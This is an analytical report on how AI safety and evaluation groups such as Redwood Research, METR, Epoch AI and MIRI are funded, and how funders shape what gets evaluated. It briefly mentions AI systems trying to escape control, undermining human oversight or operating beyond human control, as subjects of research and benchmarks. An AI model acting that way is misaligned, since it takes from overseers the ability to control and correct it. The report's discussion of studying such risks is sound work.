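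One of the groups on that list was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. At the end of 2025 it ran a public fundraiser with a target of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 people gave $1.8 million, two-thirds of it after Christmas, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched $1.6 million. MIRI raised a little over half its target, and 47% of that came from one fund. The campaign's Herfindahl index is about 0.22 if no other donor gave a large share, far below Epoch AI's 0.91. Raising money from many donors took a good deal of effort, and before larger gifts arrived MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 on fundraising. It is also one of the oldest and best-known groups in the field, so it probably fared better than the other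 groups that lost support.

Funders can withdraw individual grants quickly. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its support for one researcher days after announcing it, because it objected to public statements. Smaller funds also close. The Long-Term Future Fund used to give $5–6 million a year in small grants. It gave $1.2 million in 2025 and shut in August 2026, though a successor has replaced it.

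### Did Redwood Research lose its funding?

Redwood Research studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to escape. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* opens with the fall in Redwood's revenue from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, as evidence that independent work is fragile. The figures are correct, but the fall looks less alarming alongside the four years of tax filings in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*.

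| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.9m | $2.3m | $11.6m |
| 2022 | $12.0m | $12.8m | $10.9m |
| 2023 | $10.0m | $12.6m | $8.3m |
| 2024 | $0.02m | $2.9m | $6.5m |

Under American accounting rules, a charity normally records a firm promise of several years' money as revenue in the year of the promise, so spending that money in later years looks like a loss. Redwood's grants fit this pattern. Open Philanthropy recommended four grants totalling $9.4 million in 2021, when Redwood spent only $2.3 million. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $10.7 million "over 18 months". Cause IQ's *Redwood Research Group*, a profile built from tax records, lists the $10.7 million as a single grant made through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, so the money for all 18 months probably arrived together. Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research* (2026) dates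 a further $5.3 million to June 2023, and this amount matches a grant that came through another intermediary.

Redwood therefore began 2024 with $8.3 million in hand, nearly three times what it spent that year. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* also cites a drop in assets from $12 million to $6.5 million "in two years". The drop took one year, and two-thirds of it was matched by a fall in Redwood's liabilities, so its net assets fell by only $1.8 million.

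The timing of grants doesn't explain everything, because Redwood also shrank. Its spending fell by 77% between 2023 and 2024, partly because the 2023 figure included the transfer of a co-working space and $4.3 million to a separate organisation. But four of its best-paid technical staff also left in 2023, and the wage bill outside the top posts fell from $2.6 million to $0.1 million. The filings do not give the reasons. Redwood had $8.3 million in the bank, so a lack of money was probably not the cause.

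Redwood does depend on Open Philanthropy, whose three sets of grants come to $25.4 million, or 72% of all the contributions Redwood received in those four years. In 2026 Coefficient recommended giving Redwood more than $70 million over the next two years, enough for it to spend about twelve times as much each year as it did in 2024. If Redwood records the whole sum at once, its accounts will show another collapse in revenue a year later, even if nothing has gone wrong.

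### Would two large funders be better than one?

In 2026 an adviser to wealthy donors wrote that they would rather have two funders the size of Coefficient Giving than one twice that size. The adviser runs a consultancy and a fund that could gain from a wider spread of donations, and disclosed this.

The main argument for a second large funder is that a single programme officer can decide whether a grantee survives. The adviser had been in strategy meetings where staff asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. Two funders would also make different mistakes, because colleagues who share information and a boss are less likely to correct one another than people at separate institutions. A scandal or a fall in one fortune would not bring down the whole field, as FTX's failure might have done if FTX had been the largest donor. And a funder that is good at judging grants of $100 million may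 be too slow for a group that needs $100,000 before its money runs out.

A second funder brings these benefits only if its money comes from a separate source. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* raises this objection about a 2026 grant to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. It argues that the two largest funders in effective altruism now depend on the same volatile source. Moskovitz's part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

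One argument for relying on a single expert funder is that few people can choose grants well. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient's AI teams, argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Coefficient has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, has seen how they turned out, and knows things about grantees that they do not make public. It also starts new organisations by finding a gap and recruiting a founder to fill it, which takes much more staff time than judging applications. A rival would have to hire from the same small group of people and might end up with the same opinions.

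A commenter on Muehlhauser's post who had sometimes chosen grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund doubted that choosing them was so difficult. The fund hires people for a month or two to move millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. The commenter argued that if this works, Coefficient could do it too, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop. Muehlhauser replied that some of those groups were deliberately looking for other donors, that others were waiting for Coefficient to review them, and that in some cases Coefficient had private reasons for doubt. Neither compared the results of the two funders' grants, which would be the best evidence on the question.

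Having more funders can also lead to more harm. If ten funders judge a risky project separately and any one of them can pay for it, the most optimistic of the ten decides whether it happens. Theorists call this the unilateralist's curse. It is a good argument against having a hundred large funders, but a weaker one against having three or four who share their assessments. A single funder can also be too optimistic, and has no peers to persuade it otherwise.

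Coefficient Giving itself asks for more donors in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). It admits that it was slow to expand technical safety research and says it is glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some. It also argues that the field needs more money overall, and that policy groups benefit from funders who suit their politics or region, so a conservative think tank is better off with conservative donors. For these reasons, and because Good Ventures declines some good projects, it estimates that an outside donor's money can do two to five times as much good as Good Ventures' next dollar.

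Coefficient also reports that many of its best grantees want no more than a minority of their income from any one source. This gives smaller donors more power than the size of their gifts suggests. If an evaluator lets Good Ventures pay at most half of its budget, each extra dollar from another donor allows it to accept another dollar from Good Ventures. If it loses a $1 million donor, it may have to give up $1 million from Good Ventures as well.

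New donors may not decide independently which groups to fund. Coefficient's partnerships team was advising more than twenty donors on AI safety in 2025, and it offers to build a list of grants for anyone who gives at least $250,000 a year. A donor who follows that list makes a grantee's funding look more diverse and protects the grantee if Good Ventures leaves, but still relies on Coefficient's judgement about which groups deserve money.

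Small independent funders have found things that the large one missed. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes how four of its grantmakers gave $143,000 in 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution, for which Coefficient approved $160 million. Manifund was raising money at the time and had reason to pick a success, so the example doesn't show how often such grants succeed.

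Organisations that already depend on Coefficient may have few alternatives for a main funder. Epoch AI, for example, would need about $22.7 million a year. That is more than a third of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's record 2026 round, in which the average grant was about $550,000, and 50% more than the largest grants Macroscopic makes. Longview's clients might be able to provide that much together. The OpenAI Foundation could easily do so, but its wealth depends on the value of OpenAI, whose models Epoch AI tests.

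## How do grant size and repeat funding affect what an overseer can do?

An evaluator with one donor can be better equipped than an evaluator with ten if that donor gives more money, commits it for longer and attaches fewer conditions. There are too few AI evaluators for good statistics on how much these terms matter, but researchers have studied the same terms in charities and university laboratories, where there are thousands of cases.

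### Large gifts without conditions

The American philanthropist MacKenzie Scott gave away more than $19 billion in about five years, mostly in large gifts that recipients could spend as they chose, with little or no time limit. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a US nonprofit that studies foundations, followed the results for three years. For its final report, *Breaking the Mold* (2025), Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues surveyed the leaders of 813 recipient organisations, 43% of those they invited, and compared recipients' tax filings with those of similar charities Scott had not funded.

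The median gift was $5 million, or 77% of the recipient's budget for the previous year. The larger foundations in the Center's data typically give $123,000 at a time. Two years after the gift, the typical recipient was spending nearly 50% more than before, while the comparison charities had grown by about 25%. Recipients' cash reserves also covered twice as many months of expenses. About two-thirds of the leaders had used the money to hire people, typically two, and only ten organisations had failed to keep the permanent posts they created.

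Some of the answers concern independence as well as capacity. Since receiving the gift, 29% of leaders had started looking for funding that fitted their values and strategy better, and 10% had turned down at least one grant because it did not fit. An organisation can refuse a grant more easily when it doesn't need the money to pay next month's salaries. About half of leaders had also taken a risk they would not have considered before the gift.

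The growth figures probably exaggerate what the gifts achieved. Scott's advisers looked for organisations with stable finances, a good record and experienced leaders, and such organisations might have grown quickly anyway. The researchers matched them with charities of similar size, field and mix of income, but this doesn't account for how well a charity is run. The two-year results also cover only 512 of the original 1,087 organisations, mainly the early recipients, and Scott's gifts were largest at the start.

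The finding about reserves is more convincing, since a charity that receives a gift worth three-quarters of its annual budget will almost inevitably have more in the bank. The evidence is weakest for the most important claim, that the gifts improved the charities' work. Seventy per cent of leaders thought the money had significantly strengthened their ability to achieve their mission, but they were judging a gift they were grateful for, and about a third were collecting no information on its effects. Scott had also given the Center $10 million, although other donors paid for the study.

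Many foundation leaders worry that the recipient of a large gift will struggle to cover its costs once the money runs out. In the Center's survey of foundations, 62% named this "funding cliff" as a drawback of Scott's approach, yet only 7% of recipients expected a lot of difficulty in covering their continuing costs. It may be too early to know who is right, because even the organisations that received their gifts in 2020 had typically spent only about 60% of the money by mid-2024.

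Scott's gifts were large, unrestricted and free of deadlines, so the study can't show which of these features helped recipients. An AI evaluator that received $5 million for a single named project might gain much less. The study also covers only single gifts, so it offers little evidence on what happens when an organisation depends on a funder to renew its grant.

### When renewed grants arrive late

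Biomedical laboratories in the United States depend heavily on grant renewals. Their standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the R01, lasts four or five years, after which the lead scientist must apply to renew it. Sometimes the NIH approves the renewal but the new money arrives after the old has run out.

Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, used these delays to measure how interruptions affect the people a grant supports. They studied only grants that the NIH renewed, so they were not comparing successful laboratories with failed ones. Between 2005 and 2018, more than a fifth of those renewals came over 30 days late. The researchers linked university payment records to tax and census data to follow laboratory staff into their next jobs or out of the country.

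The method, called difference-in-differences, measures how people's careers changed after the grant's expiry date in the interrupted laboratories and subtracts the change over the same period in laboratories that were paid on time. This removes fixed differences between the two groups and trends that affect everyone. It assumes that careers in the two groups would have changed in the same way without the delay, which is plausible because they did so before the grants expired.

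In laboratories with a single R01, an interruption in funding raised a staff member's chance of having no job in the United States by 3 percentage points, or about 40%, and the effect lasted at least five years. About half of these people seem to have left the country. They were 90% less likely to publish in any given year. Those who stayed in American jobs earned 20% less than their colleagues in uninterrupted laboratories. Graduate students and junior researchers were affected most, while the delays had no detectable effect on the jobs of faculty members, whose university contracts protected them.

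Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than gaps of one to three months. One scientist described a technician who had started looking for another job because of the uncertainty and had moved by the time the money came. A funder who intends to renew a grant but says so late can therefore do much of the harm of a funder who stops.

Laboratories with more than one R01 were unaffected because they had other money to spend while they waited. That money also came from the NIH, so the protection did not depend on having several funders. An AI evaluator could get similar protection from two grants by one foundation that end in different years, although this would not help if the foundation left the field.

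The study carries over fairly well to AI evaluators, which also pay skilled people from grants that expire. But an unemployed biologist may have few good options, whereas an engineer who can test advanced AI models could probably get a job at a frontier developer, perhaps for more money. A funding gap would therefore hurt the engineer less than the biologist, but the evaluator might lose its staff even faster than a biology lab would.

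### Does it help to have many sources of income?

Diversifying a charity's income has only a small average effect on its finances, according to a meta-analysis by Hung and Hager (2019), which combined the results of many earlier studies. The average is small because some studies found that diversification helped, while others found that it made no difference or did harm. The meta-analysis tested the common advice that charity managers should spread their income across as many sources as possible. *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health*, in Nonprofit Quarterly, explains the findings for managers.

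Every source of income takes money, time and attention. Government contracts involve applications, monitoring and reports, a fundraising campaign needs software and sustained effort, and a business needs products and may lose money. Some grants don't cover the full cost of the work they pay for, so a charity has to make up the rest from its unrestricted funds. One source can also reduce another, as when donors see a large government contract and conclude that the charity doesn't need them.

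Dealing with funders takes up a larger share of staff time at small organisations. Suppose that applying to a funder, meeting its staff and writing its reports takes six weeks of someone's time each year, whatever the size of the grant. Ten funders would then take up 60 weeks, more than one full-time job. That would be less than 3% of staff time at an evaluator with fifty employees, but more than 20% at one with five.

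Two individual studies also cast doubt on the standard advice to diversify. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* analysed the tax filings of 11,335 American emergency charities from 2003 to 2020 and found that diversification damaged their finances. Investors who diversify usually accept a lower expected return in exchange for safety, but an older study of nonprofits in general, *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility*, warns that a charity may give up income and get little stability in return.

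This research usually looks at diversification across types of income, such as donations, government contracts and sales, so it mostly doesn't address reliance on a dominant donor. Hung and Hager describe a thrift shop funded entirely by individual contributions as having concentrated income, though it may have hundreds of supporters. By this measure, METR's income is extremely concentrated because almost all of it comes from donations, even though it lists many donors. Epoch AI looks more diverse because it has both donations and consultancy clients, though almost all its disclosed donations come from Coefficient Giving. Weak results for diversification across types of income therefore don't show that an evaluator can safely rely on a single donor.

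### How long would the money last?

Imagine an evaluator that raises and spends $10 million a year and has $5 million in reserve. If it loses a funder, its reserve has to cover the missing income until it replaces the funder or cuts costs. The number of months it can carry on unchanged is the reserve divided by the yearly shortfall, multiplied by twelve.

| Share of income the lost funder gave | Yearly shortfall | Time until the reserve runs out |
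|---|---|---|
| 95% | $9.5m | About 6 months |
| 40% | $4m | 15 months |
| 10% | $1m | 5 years |

NIH applicants typically wait 8 to 20 months between applying for a grant and receiving the money, according to Tham and colleagues. Foundations may be faster, but if they took as long, an evaluator that lost 95% of its income would run out of money before even the quickest replacement grant arrived. An evaluator that lost 40% would have a reasonable chance of surviving, and one that lost 10% would have ample time to replace the money.

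A larger reserve can make up for having few donors. The evaluator that gets 95% of its income from one funder could also last 15 months if its reserve were about $11.9 million rather than $5 million. A dominant funder can therefore reduce the danger it creates by giving enough unrestricted money for the evaluator to build a reserve. A funder that pays only for named projects, and expects the evaluator to spend every dollar on them, leaves it vulnerable if the funding stops.

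Spreading income across donors can protect an organisation from disaster even if it does little for its average finances. Suppose every donor independently has a 10% chance of leaving in any year. An evaluator with one donor then has a 10% chance of losing everything. An evaluator with ten equal donors also loses a tenth of its income on average, but has only about a 1 in 600 chance of losing half or more. But it has a 65% chance of losing at least one donor, so its director will spend part of most years looking for a new one.

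The example assumes that donors decide independently. Donors who share a source of wealth or an adviser may leave together, which would remove most of the protection.

### METR can raise money faster than it can hire

For AI evaluators, the evidence on funding consists mainly of single cases and expert opinion. METR is a useful case because its income grew quickly. It describes the roughly $17 million it received through the Audacious Project in 2024 as its first funding on an institutional scale.

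In an earlier forum post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR's main constraint was finding excellent researchers and engineers, but that fundraising also limited its recruiting to some degree because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. By the summer of 2026, Barnes was saying that METR could raise the money it needed and that the supply of talent was holding it back, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of an interview with Business Insider. METR had 35 staff and was offering up to $503,000 a year, but Barnes wanted a team many times larger.

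If all 35 earned the top rate, METR's pay would total $17.6 million a year, slightly more than its share of the Audacious Project money. Most of them presumably earn less, but a grant that seemed enormous in 2024 may now pay for only a year or two of work. Salaries have also kept rising. At the end of August 2026, METR advertised a job investigating computer break-ins at $402,048 to $578,583, according to *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a blog post hostile to METR.

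METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI companies. But developers can also offer shares, which a nonprofit can't, and these may be worth more than the salary. Even if METR could match the whole package, some of the people it would be competing for already work at other evaluators. Hiring them would increase METR's capacity without increasing the field's.

The shortage will matter more as governments require outside audits. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the skills to staff independent verification organisations at the level a strong law would require, such as the one proposed in Massachusetts. Training more people may also take longer than many realise. Money for training could eventually relieve the shortage, but a large grant to an existing evaluator will not produce many new auditors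 within a year.

Other specialists consider funding the main obstacle. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 experts about how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control. They concluded that sustained funding from outside the industry would do more for independent monitoring than any other structural change. This was their judgement, not a measured effect, and they were arguing for a new international monitoring body that would need such funding. Their view is compatible with Barnes's, because an established evaluator with many donors may be short of staff even if a new body would first need money.

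Evaluators also need money for routine work that donors seldom name in a grant, such as security monitoring. Ottenheimer's post recounts that in August 2026 METR disclosed the theft of an API key, a password that lets software use an AI model. The thief used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks before anyone at METR noticed, equal to about 7% of everything METR spent in 2024. A grant to test a particular model would probably not pay for someone to watch for such misuse.

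### Steady renewals at Epoch AI

Epoch AI shows how an organisation can grow through repeated grants from one funder. Coefficient Giving gave it $1.96 million in general support in June 2022, $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Only about 7% of the Coefficient money on Epoch AI's funding list is for a named purpose, such as a computing budget or a public tracker of data centres, and Epoch AI could choose how to use the rest.

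Coefficient probably renewed its support because Epoch AI was already doing well, so the growth is not simply a result of the grants. But Epoch AI would have struggled to grow that fast if it had needed to persuade a different donor each year.

Epoch AI received general grants from Coefficient every April from 2023 to 2025, then none for 18 months. If Coefficient meant the 2025 grant to last a year, Epoch AI had a gap of about six months, longer than many of the delays that drove people out of American laboratories. Epoch AI doesn't publish how long each grant was meant to last, so there may have been no gap. It also had other money to fall back on, including client fees and $3.3 million in project grants from Coefficient in March and July 2026, similar to the protection that laboratories got from a second R01.

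### Small groups and large legal costs

A small campaign group can face costs it did not plan for. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, or legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). At the time, Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had become a competitor, was suing to stop it from changing its corporate structure. OpenAI suggested that Musk might be behind some of its critics.

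One of them was the Midas Project, a watchdog founded by Tyler Johnston. OpenAI subpoenaed it for information about Musk's funding and for documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure. In *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, Johnston pointed out that the group's tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 for the previous year, so any funding from Musk would have been small. The Midas Project was subpoenaed even though it had published its accounts, and a list of its donors would not have met OpenAI's other demands.

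According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI's Jason Kwon defended the subpoenas as part of the Musk case, saying they were meant to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. Kwon also said that Encode, an advocacy group that received one, had sided with Musk early on. OpenAI had a reasonable interest in knowing whether a rival was paying its critics, but that explains the question about Musk much better than it explains the demand for the Midas Project's communications with journalists.

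Whatever OpenAI's motive, small groups bore a disproportionate cost. If a lawyer charged $500 an hour and needed 100 hours to respond to a subpoena, the bill would be $50,000, which is more than two-thirds of the Midas Project's yearly income but only 0.6% of what METR spent in 2024. The smaller group would have to pay it out of money meant for its work, and a donor who gave $50,000 for a research project might not let it be spent on legal fees.

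A larger grant would not solve every problem. Johnston said that insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of news about the subpoena, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. Being uninsurable could constrain a group as effectively as intimidation, Johnston argued, and it is harder to fix with a donation. *OpenAI #15*, a commentary sharply critical of the company, suggests a possible remedy that doesn't depend on funding, which is to ask the court to bar OpenAI from sending nonprofits any more subpoenas unless a judge has reviewed them.

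## How do funders shape what gets examined?

Epoch AI can spend most of the money it gets from Coefficient Giving as it likes, but many grants are for a set topic. A funder who wants a question studied can offer money for it and wait for applicants. How much this changes what gets studied depends partly on how willing researchers are to leave the subjects they know.

### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

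The NIH, the American funder of biomedical research, often lets scientists propose their own projects. It also issues requests for applications, each setting aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children. Myers (2020) used these requests in *The Elasticity of Science* to estimate how much money it takes to get a biomedical scientist to switch topics.

Myers first needed to measure how far a request was from a scientist's earlier work, and used an algorithm that compares documents term by term. A term gets a high weight in a document if the document uses it often and few other documents use it at all. For each term, the algorithm multiplies the weights in the two documents, and then it adds up the results:

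similarity(a, b) = w₁(a) × w₁(b) + w₂(a) × w₂(b) + …

Two papers that both discuss a rare virus at length therefore score high, while two that share only common words score low.

Myers then looked at who applied, assuming that scientists weigh the money on offer and their chance of winning it against the trouble of applying, which grows with the distance from their usual work. Requests differ in both money and distance, so Myers could work out how much more money makes up for a given increase in distance. If a scientist is as likely to apply for $4 million on a distant topic as for $1 million on a close one, it takes four times the money to make up for the extra distance.

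That is about what Myers found for one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) of similarity. In the abstract of an early version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers puts the price at an extra $1 million a year and calls the change of direction "qualitatively small". An example in the online appendix starts with a trial of a Zika vaccine in monkeys. The possible next projects, all in virology, range from one standard deviation closer than average to one further away, and include a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine and a new way to track genetic changes in viruses.

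*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) reports that scientists would expect roughly $4 million to change their work by 30%, a degree of change that is common in the data. None of the NIH's usual types of grant pays that much.

Myers compared applicants for targeted NIH grants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the agency's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had requested, but both effects faded after four to five years. The grants may still have been good value, because they seem to have attracted more productive scientists.

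A call for proposals therefore mostly attracts people who already work on related topics. Its main effect is to decide which of them can afford to continue, so it selects researchers more than it influences them. Redirecting AI evaluators probably costs less than redirecting biologists, because an evaluator can often write a different test for the same computers, while a biologist may need a new instrument that costs over $100,000. Students should cost even less to redirect, since they have not yet specialised. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* reports that the MATS Program, which it helps to fund, trains more than 100 aspiring AI safety researchers a year. Programmes like this may affect the field's agenda more than any grant to an established laboratory.

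### Foundations and Black protest

Scholars have long argued over whether foundations changed what campaign groups fought for. Jenkins and Eckert (1986) combined newspaper records of Black protest in the United States with data on grants to civil rights organisations. According to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university lecture slides, they found that outside money followed protest. The money went mainly to moderate organisations, especially after the mid-1960s, and it "channeled" the movement in a more moderate direction. Funding declined after 1973, once the disruption had died down.

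Channelling can happen without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a movement has ten moderate and ten militant groups, all with the same number of staff, and foundations give the moderates enough money to double theirs. The moderates then employ two-thirds of the movement's staff, though no group's aims have changed.

The rival reading is that funders followed the movement. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* quotes Jenkins and Halcli, who studied foundation grants to social movements from 1953 to 1990 and concluded that this support was "overwhelmingly reactive" to protest. The lecture slides also describe a 1984 study by Haines, who found that funding for moderate Black organisations rose between 1950 and 1970 and thought that militant groups had caused the rise. If so, militant groups were influencing the foundations. Jenkins and Eckert found some grants to militant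 groups that seemed meant to support rather than tame them. *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (Dobson, 2014) describes the foundations' support as modest but useful.

A funder who arrives late can still affect which groups last. The Rockefeller Archive Center notes that the Ford Foundation's grants in the late 1960s favoured established organisations in education and law. Jenkins, Carmichael and colleagues found in *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement* that foundations also favoured older environmental groups and those that avoided protest. More than half of the grants went to the top 20 recipients, a third of which had been leading recipients for over five decades.

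### The NAACP and the Garland Fund

One dispute about a funder's influence concerns the lawsuits that led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) began them with a grant from the Garland Fund, a small left-wing foundation. Francis argues in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019) that the Fund captured the NAACP's agenda and moved its focus from racial violence to education.

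Francis read the minutes of the NAACP's board from 1911 to 1940 and sorted the discussions by subject. Racial violence received the most attention in every year up to 1931, after which discussion of education rose sharply. The Fund's founder had not wanted to control the groups it supported, and for years the Fund only responded to applications. Its early grants to the NAACP included about $3,400 for publicity against lynching. In May 1929, shortly before the NAACP's board turned more to education, the Fund's board stopped accepting applications and decided to pay only for projects that its own members or committees proposed.

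A plan from that autumn budgeted about $300,000, of which $10,000, the smallest item, was for work on lynching. The version the board approved in 1930, by six votes to five, promised the NAACP $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, railway cars, juries and housing, and nothing for work on lynching. The NAACP was in a poor position to object, because no foundation or large donor had supported it before the Garland Fund. Walter White, who negotiated for the NAACP, wrote to the Fund's treasurer, Morris Ernst, "I will give you what you want." Francis reads this as reluctant compliance, but White was also complaining that the NAACP had already supplied the cost figures Ernst was asking for, so some of his irritation may have been about paperwork.

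Witt (2022) replies in *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* that the NAACP's leaders had argued for the education campaign themselves. One of them, W. E. B. Du Bois, had asked the Fund for money to study unequal schools in the South. Another, James Weldon Johnson, who also sat on the Fund's board, argued that support for Black schools would help Black workers take their place in industry and the labour movement. Ernst (2020), in *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund*, summarises Witt's view as the opposite of capture, with the NAACP's leaders subtly turning the Fund's resources towards an agenda they already had.

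Witt also points out that the lawsuits took only 3% of the Fund's spending, and that the stock market crash reduced the grant to barely $30,000. But a grant that is small for a foundation can be the largest its recipient has ever been offered, and the NAACP drew up its plans while it still expected $100,000. The crash also caused some of the narrowing that Francis describes. When only $10,000 was available, the NAACP's lawyer dropped the work on transport and kept the work on schools.

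Johnson's changing advice shows how hard it is to settle the matter. In 1924 Johnson gave the Fund five suggestions, with lynching first and school funding last, which supports Francis's view of what the NAACP would have chosen for itself. By 1930 Johnson was promoting the schools plan, perhaps out of conviction or because the other directors would vote for it. The records do show that the Fund gained far more say over the agenda once it began designing the projects itself.

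### How a request for proposals sets an agenda

A request for proposals falls between those two ways of giving because the funder sets the topic and applicants design the projects. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) used this method to expand AI evaluation, asking for benchmarks, or standard tests, that would measure how well AI agents handle consequential real-world tasks.

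*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a forum post, found that 68% of the $28 million Open Philanthropy granted for technical AI safety in 2024, or about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks. Most of these grants were related to the request for benchmarks, and funding for all other technical safety work had fallen significantly. The writer spent a few hours sorting the grants by subject, mostly going by their names, so some are probably in the wrong category. The share also depends on the total, since $19 million is about 11% of the $168 million that Coefficient now reports for 2024 on a wider definition.

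Nobody seems to have published a similar count for 2025 or 2026, but evaluation has probably become a smaller share of a much larger budget. Coefficient's 2026 recommendation for Redwood Research, which studies control rather than evaluation, is more than three times the post's 2024 total for all evaluations. Evaluators' funding may have grown too, as Epoch AI's three-year renewal suggests.

Open Philanthropy issued a second request for proposals in early 2025, offering $200,000 to $5 million for projects lasting six months to two years. Proposed benchmarks had to test AI agents on abilities directly relevant to a global catastrophe, such as automating AI research, attacking computer systems or undermining human oversight. Applicants could suggest other abilities only if they explained specifically why a catastrophe would require them. The rules were looser for research on evaluation methods,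 as long as the results could carry over to dangerous abilities.

A researcher might want to test whether a recruitment system marks down older applicants. The test could be well designed, cheap and badly needed, but it would not qualify as a benchmark under this request for proposals. The funder has not forbidden the work, while a colleague who tests models for hacking skills can now hire two assistants. In a few years there will be more tests of hacking and more people who know how to run them.

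A request can also affect what governments test. The first request helped pay for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and LAB-Bench, which covers skills used in biological research. The British and American government institutes used both when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Institutes that have to test a model quickly tend to use tests that already exist. A donor's choice of topic in 2023 therefore affected what two governments learned about new models soon afterwards.

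Open Philanthropy's reason was that existing tests were too easy and covered only some of the dangers. Similarly, NIH staff told Myers that they write the agency's requests to fill "portfolio gaps", areas of science in which it has no active grants. Filling gaps is a good reason for a funder to set topics, because the most valuable work to fund may be work that nobody else would pay for. But funders will notice only the gaps in subjects they already consider important.

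### Catastrophic risks and everyday harms

Lawmakers may now be making the same choice of subject. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that current plans for IVOs concentrate on the most advanced models and on catastrophic risk. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 cover developers' assessments of catastrophic risk, and two federal proposals from the summer of 2026 have the same focus. The paper's survey of the laws includes a partial exception, a pilot programme in Connecticut that will assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state. Kalkar and her colleagues want IVOs to examine AI systems where people use them. An employer might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the screening might need an outside check. All four writers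 belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, which could gain from a wider remit.

Everyday AI systems get far less scrutiny in poorer countries. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) found fewer than twenty published outside audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over ten years. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, Eticas, audited a national system that scored 3.9 million children for welfare risks and found that in practice it detected poverty, but the report was never released.

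Galdon Clavell and Magaard think the main problem is funding, because auditors develop skills when someone pays for audits. They want the development banks and foundations that fund AI systems to make independent evaluation a condition of their money. Eticas, an auditor, would benefit from such a rule, but its experience also shows directly how funders affect an evaluator's methods. For thirteen assessments with the German development agency GIZ, it used a lighter method adapted to the agency's needs instead of its full audit protocol.

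It is less clear that money for catastrophic risks causes the neglect of everyday ones. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this claim the "distraction argument", which holds that worry about unlikely disasters draws talent, money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. To measure how separate safety and ethics research are, they mapped who wrote with whom in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two.

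Roytburg and Miller did not study funding, so the split may come from training or interests. Their data also show little sign that safety had displaced ethics, with 2,959 papers classed as purely about ethics and 2,874 as purely about safety. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used the vocabulary of both fields, which suggests that the fields are less separate than the main figure implies.

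*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel et al., 2025) suggests that third parties do examine everyday harms and that developers neglect them. The study compared 186 developer reports with published third-party evaluations. Developers reported little on matters such as bias and environmental impact, while third parties covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly.

Everyday harms may also be harder to turn into a standard test. Roytburg and Miller describe a "scoping argument", which holds that calls for justice or inclusivity are often too vague for an engineer to act on. This may explain why funders who want benchmarks choose hacking over fairness. But the argument doesn't apply to all everyday harms. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite three audits in India that found commercial face or speech recognition worked much worse for Indian users.

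Donors who fear a catastrophe can reply that they would never have paid for audits of recruitment software. They funded tests that hardly anyone else would, and other foundations can still support different work. This is a good answer to the concern about money, but funding can also affect which dangers a legislature addresses, because its time is limited. If it passes only one AI audit law in a decade, that law will probably focus on the dangers for which tests and evaluators already exist.

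### Do evaluations help the companies?

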